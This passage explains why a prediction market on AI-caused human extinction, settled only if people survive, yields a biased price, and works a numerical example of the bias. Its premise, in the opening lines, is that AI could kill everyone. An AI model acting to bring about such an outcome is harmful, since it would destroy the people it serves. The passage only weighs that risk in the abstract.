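The market settles only if humanity survives, so the winners can use their winnings, but this condition also biases the price. Suppose a trader thinks AI's chance of killing everyone is equally likely to be 60% or 1%. Her estimate today is the average, 30.5%. If people are still alive in 2100, the probability that the true figure was 60% falls from 50% to about 29%, because humanity would survive a 60% danger only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for a 1% danger. If the judges have by then discovered the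 true figure and give it as their answer, she should expect that answer to average 18%, so that is the price she should pay.

The judges could avoid this bias by reporting the probability justified by the evidence available in 2023, which is 30.5% in this example. They are meant to do this in the market, but they would have to set aside everything they had learned since, including that they had survived.
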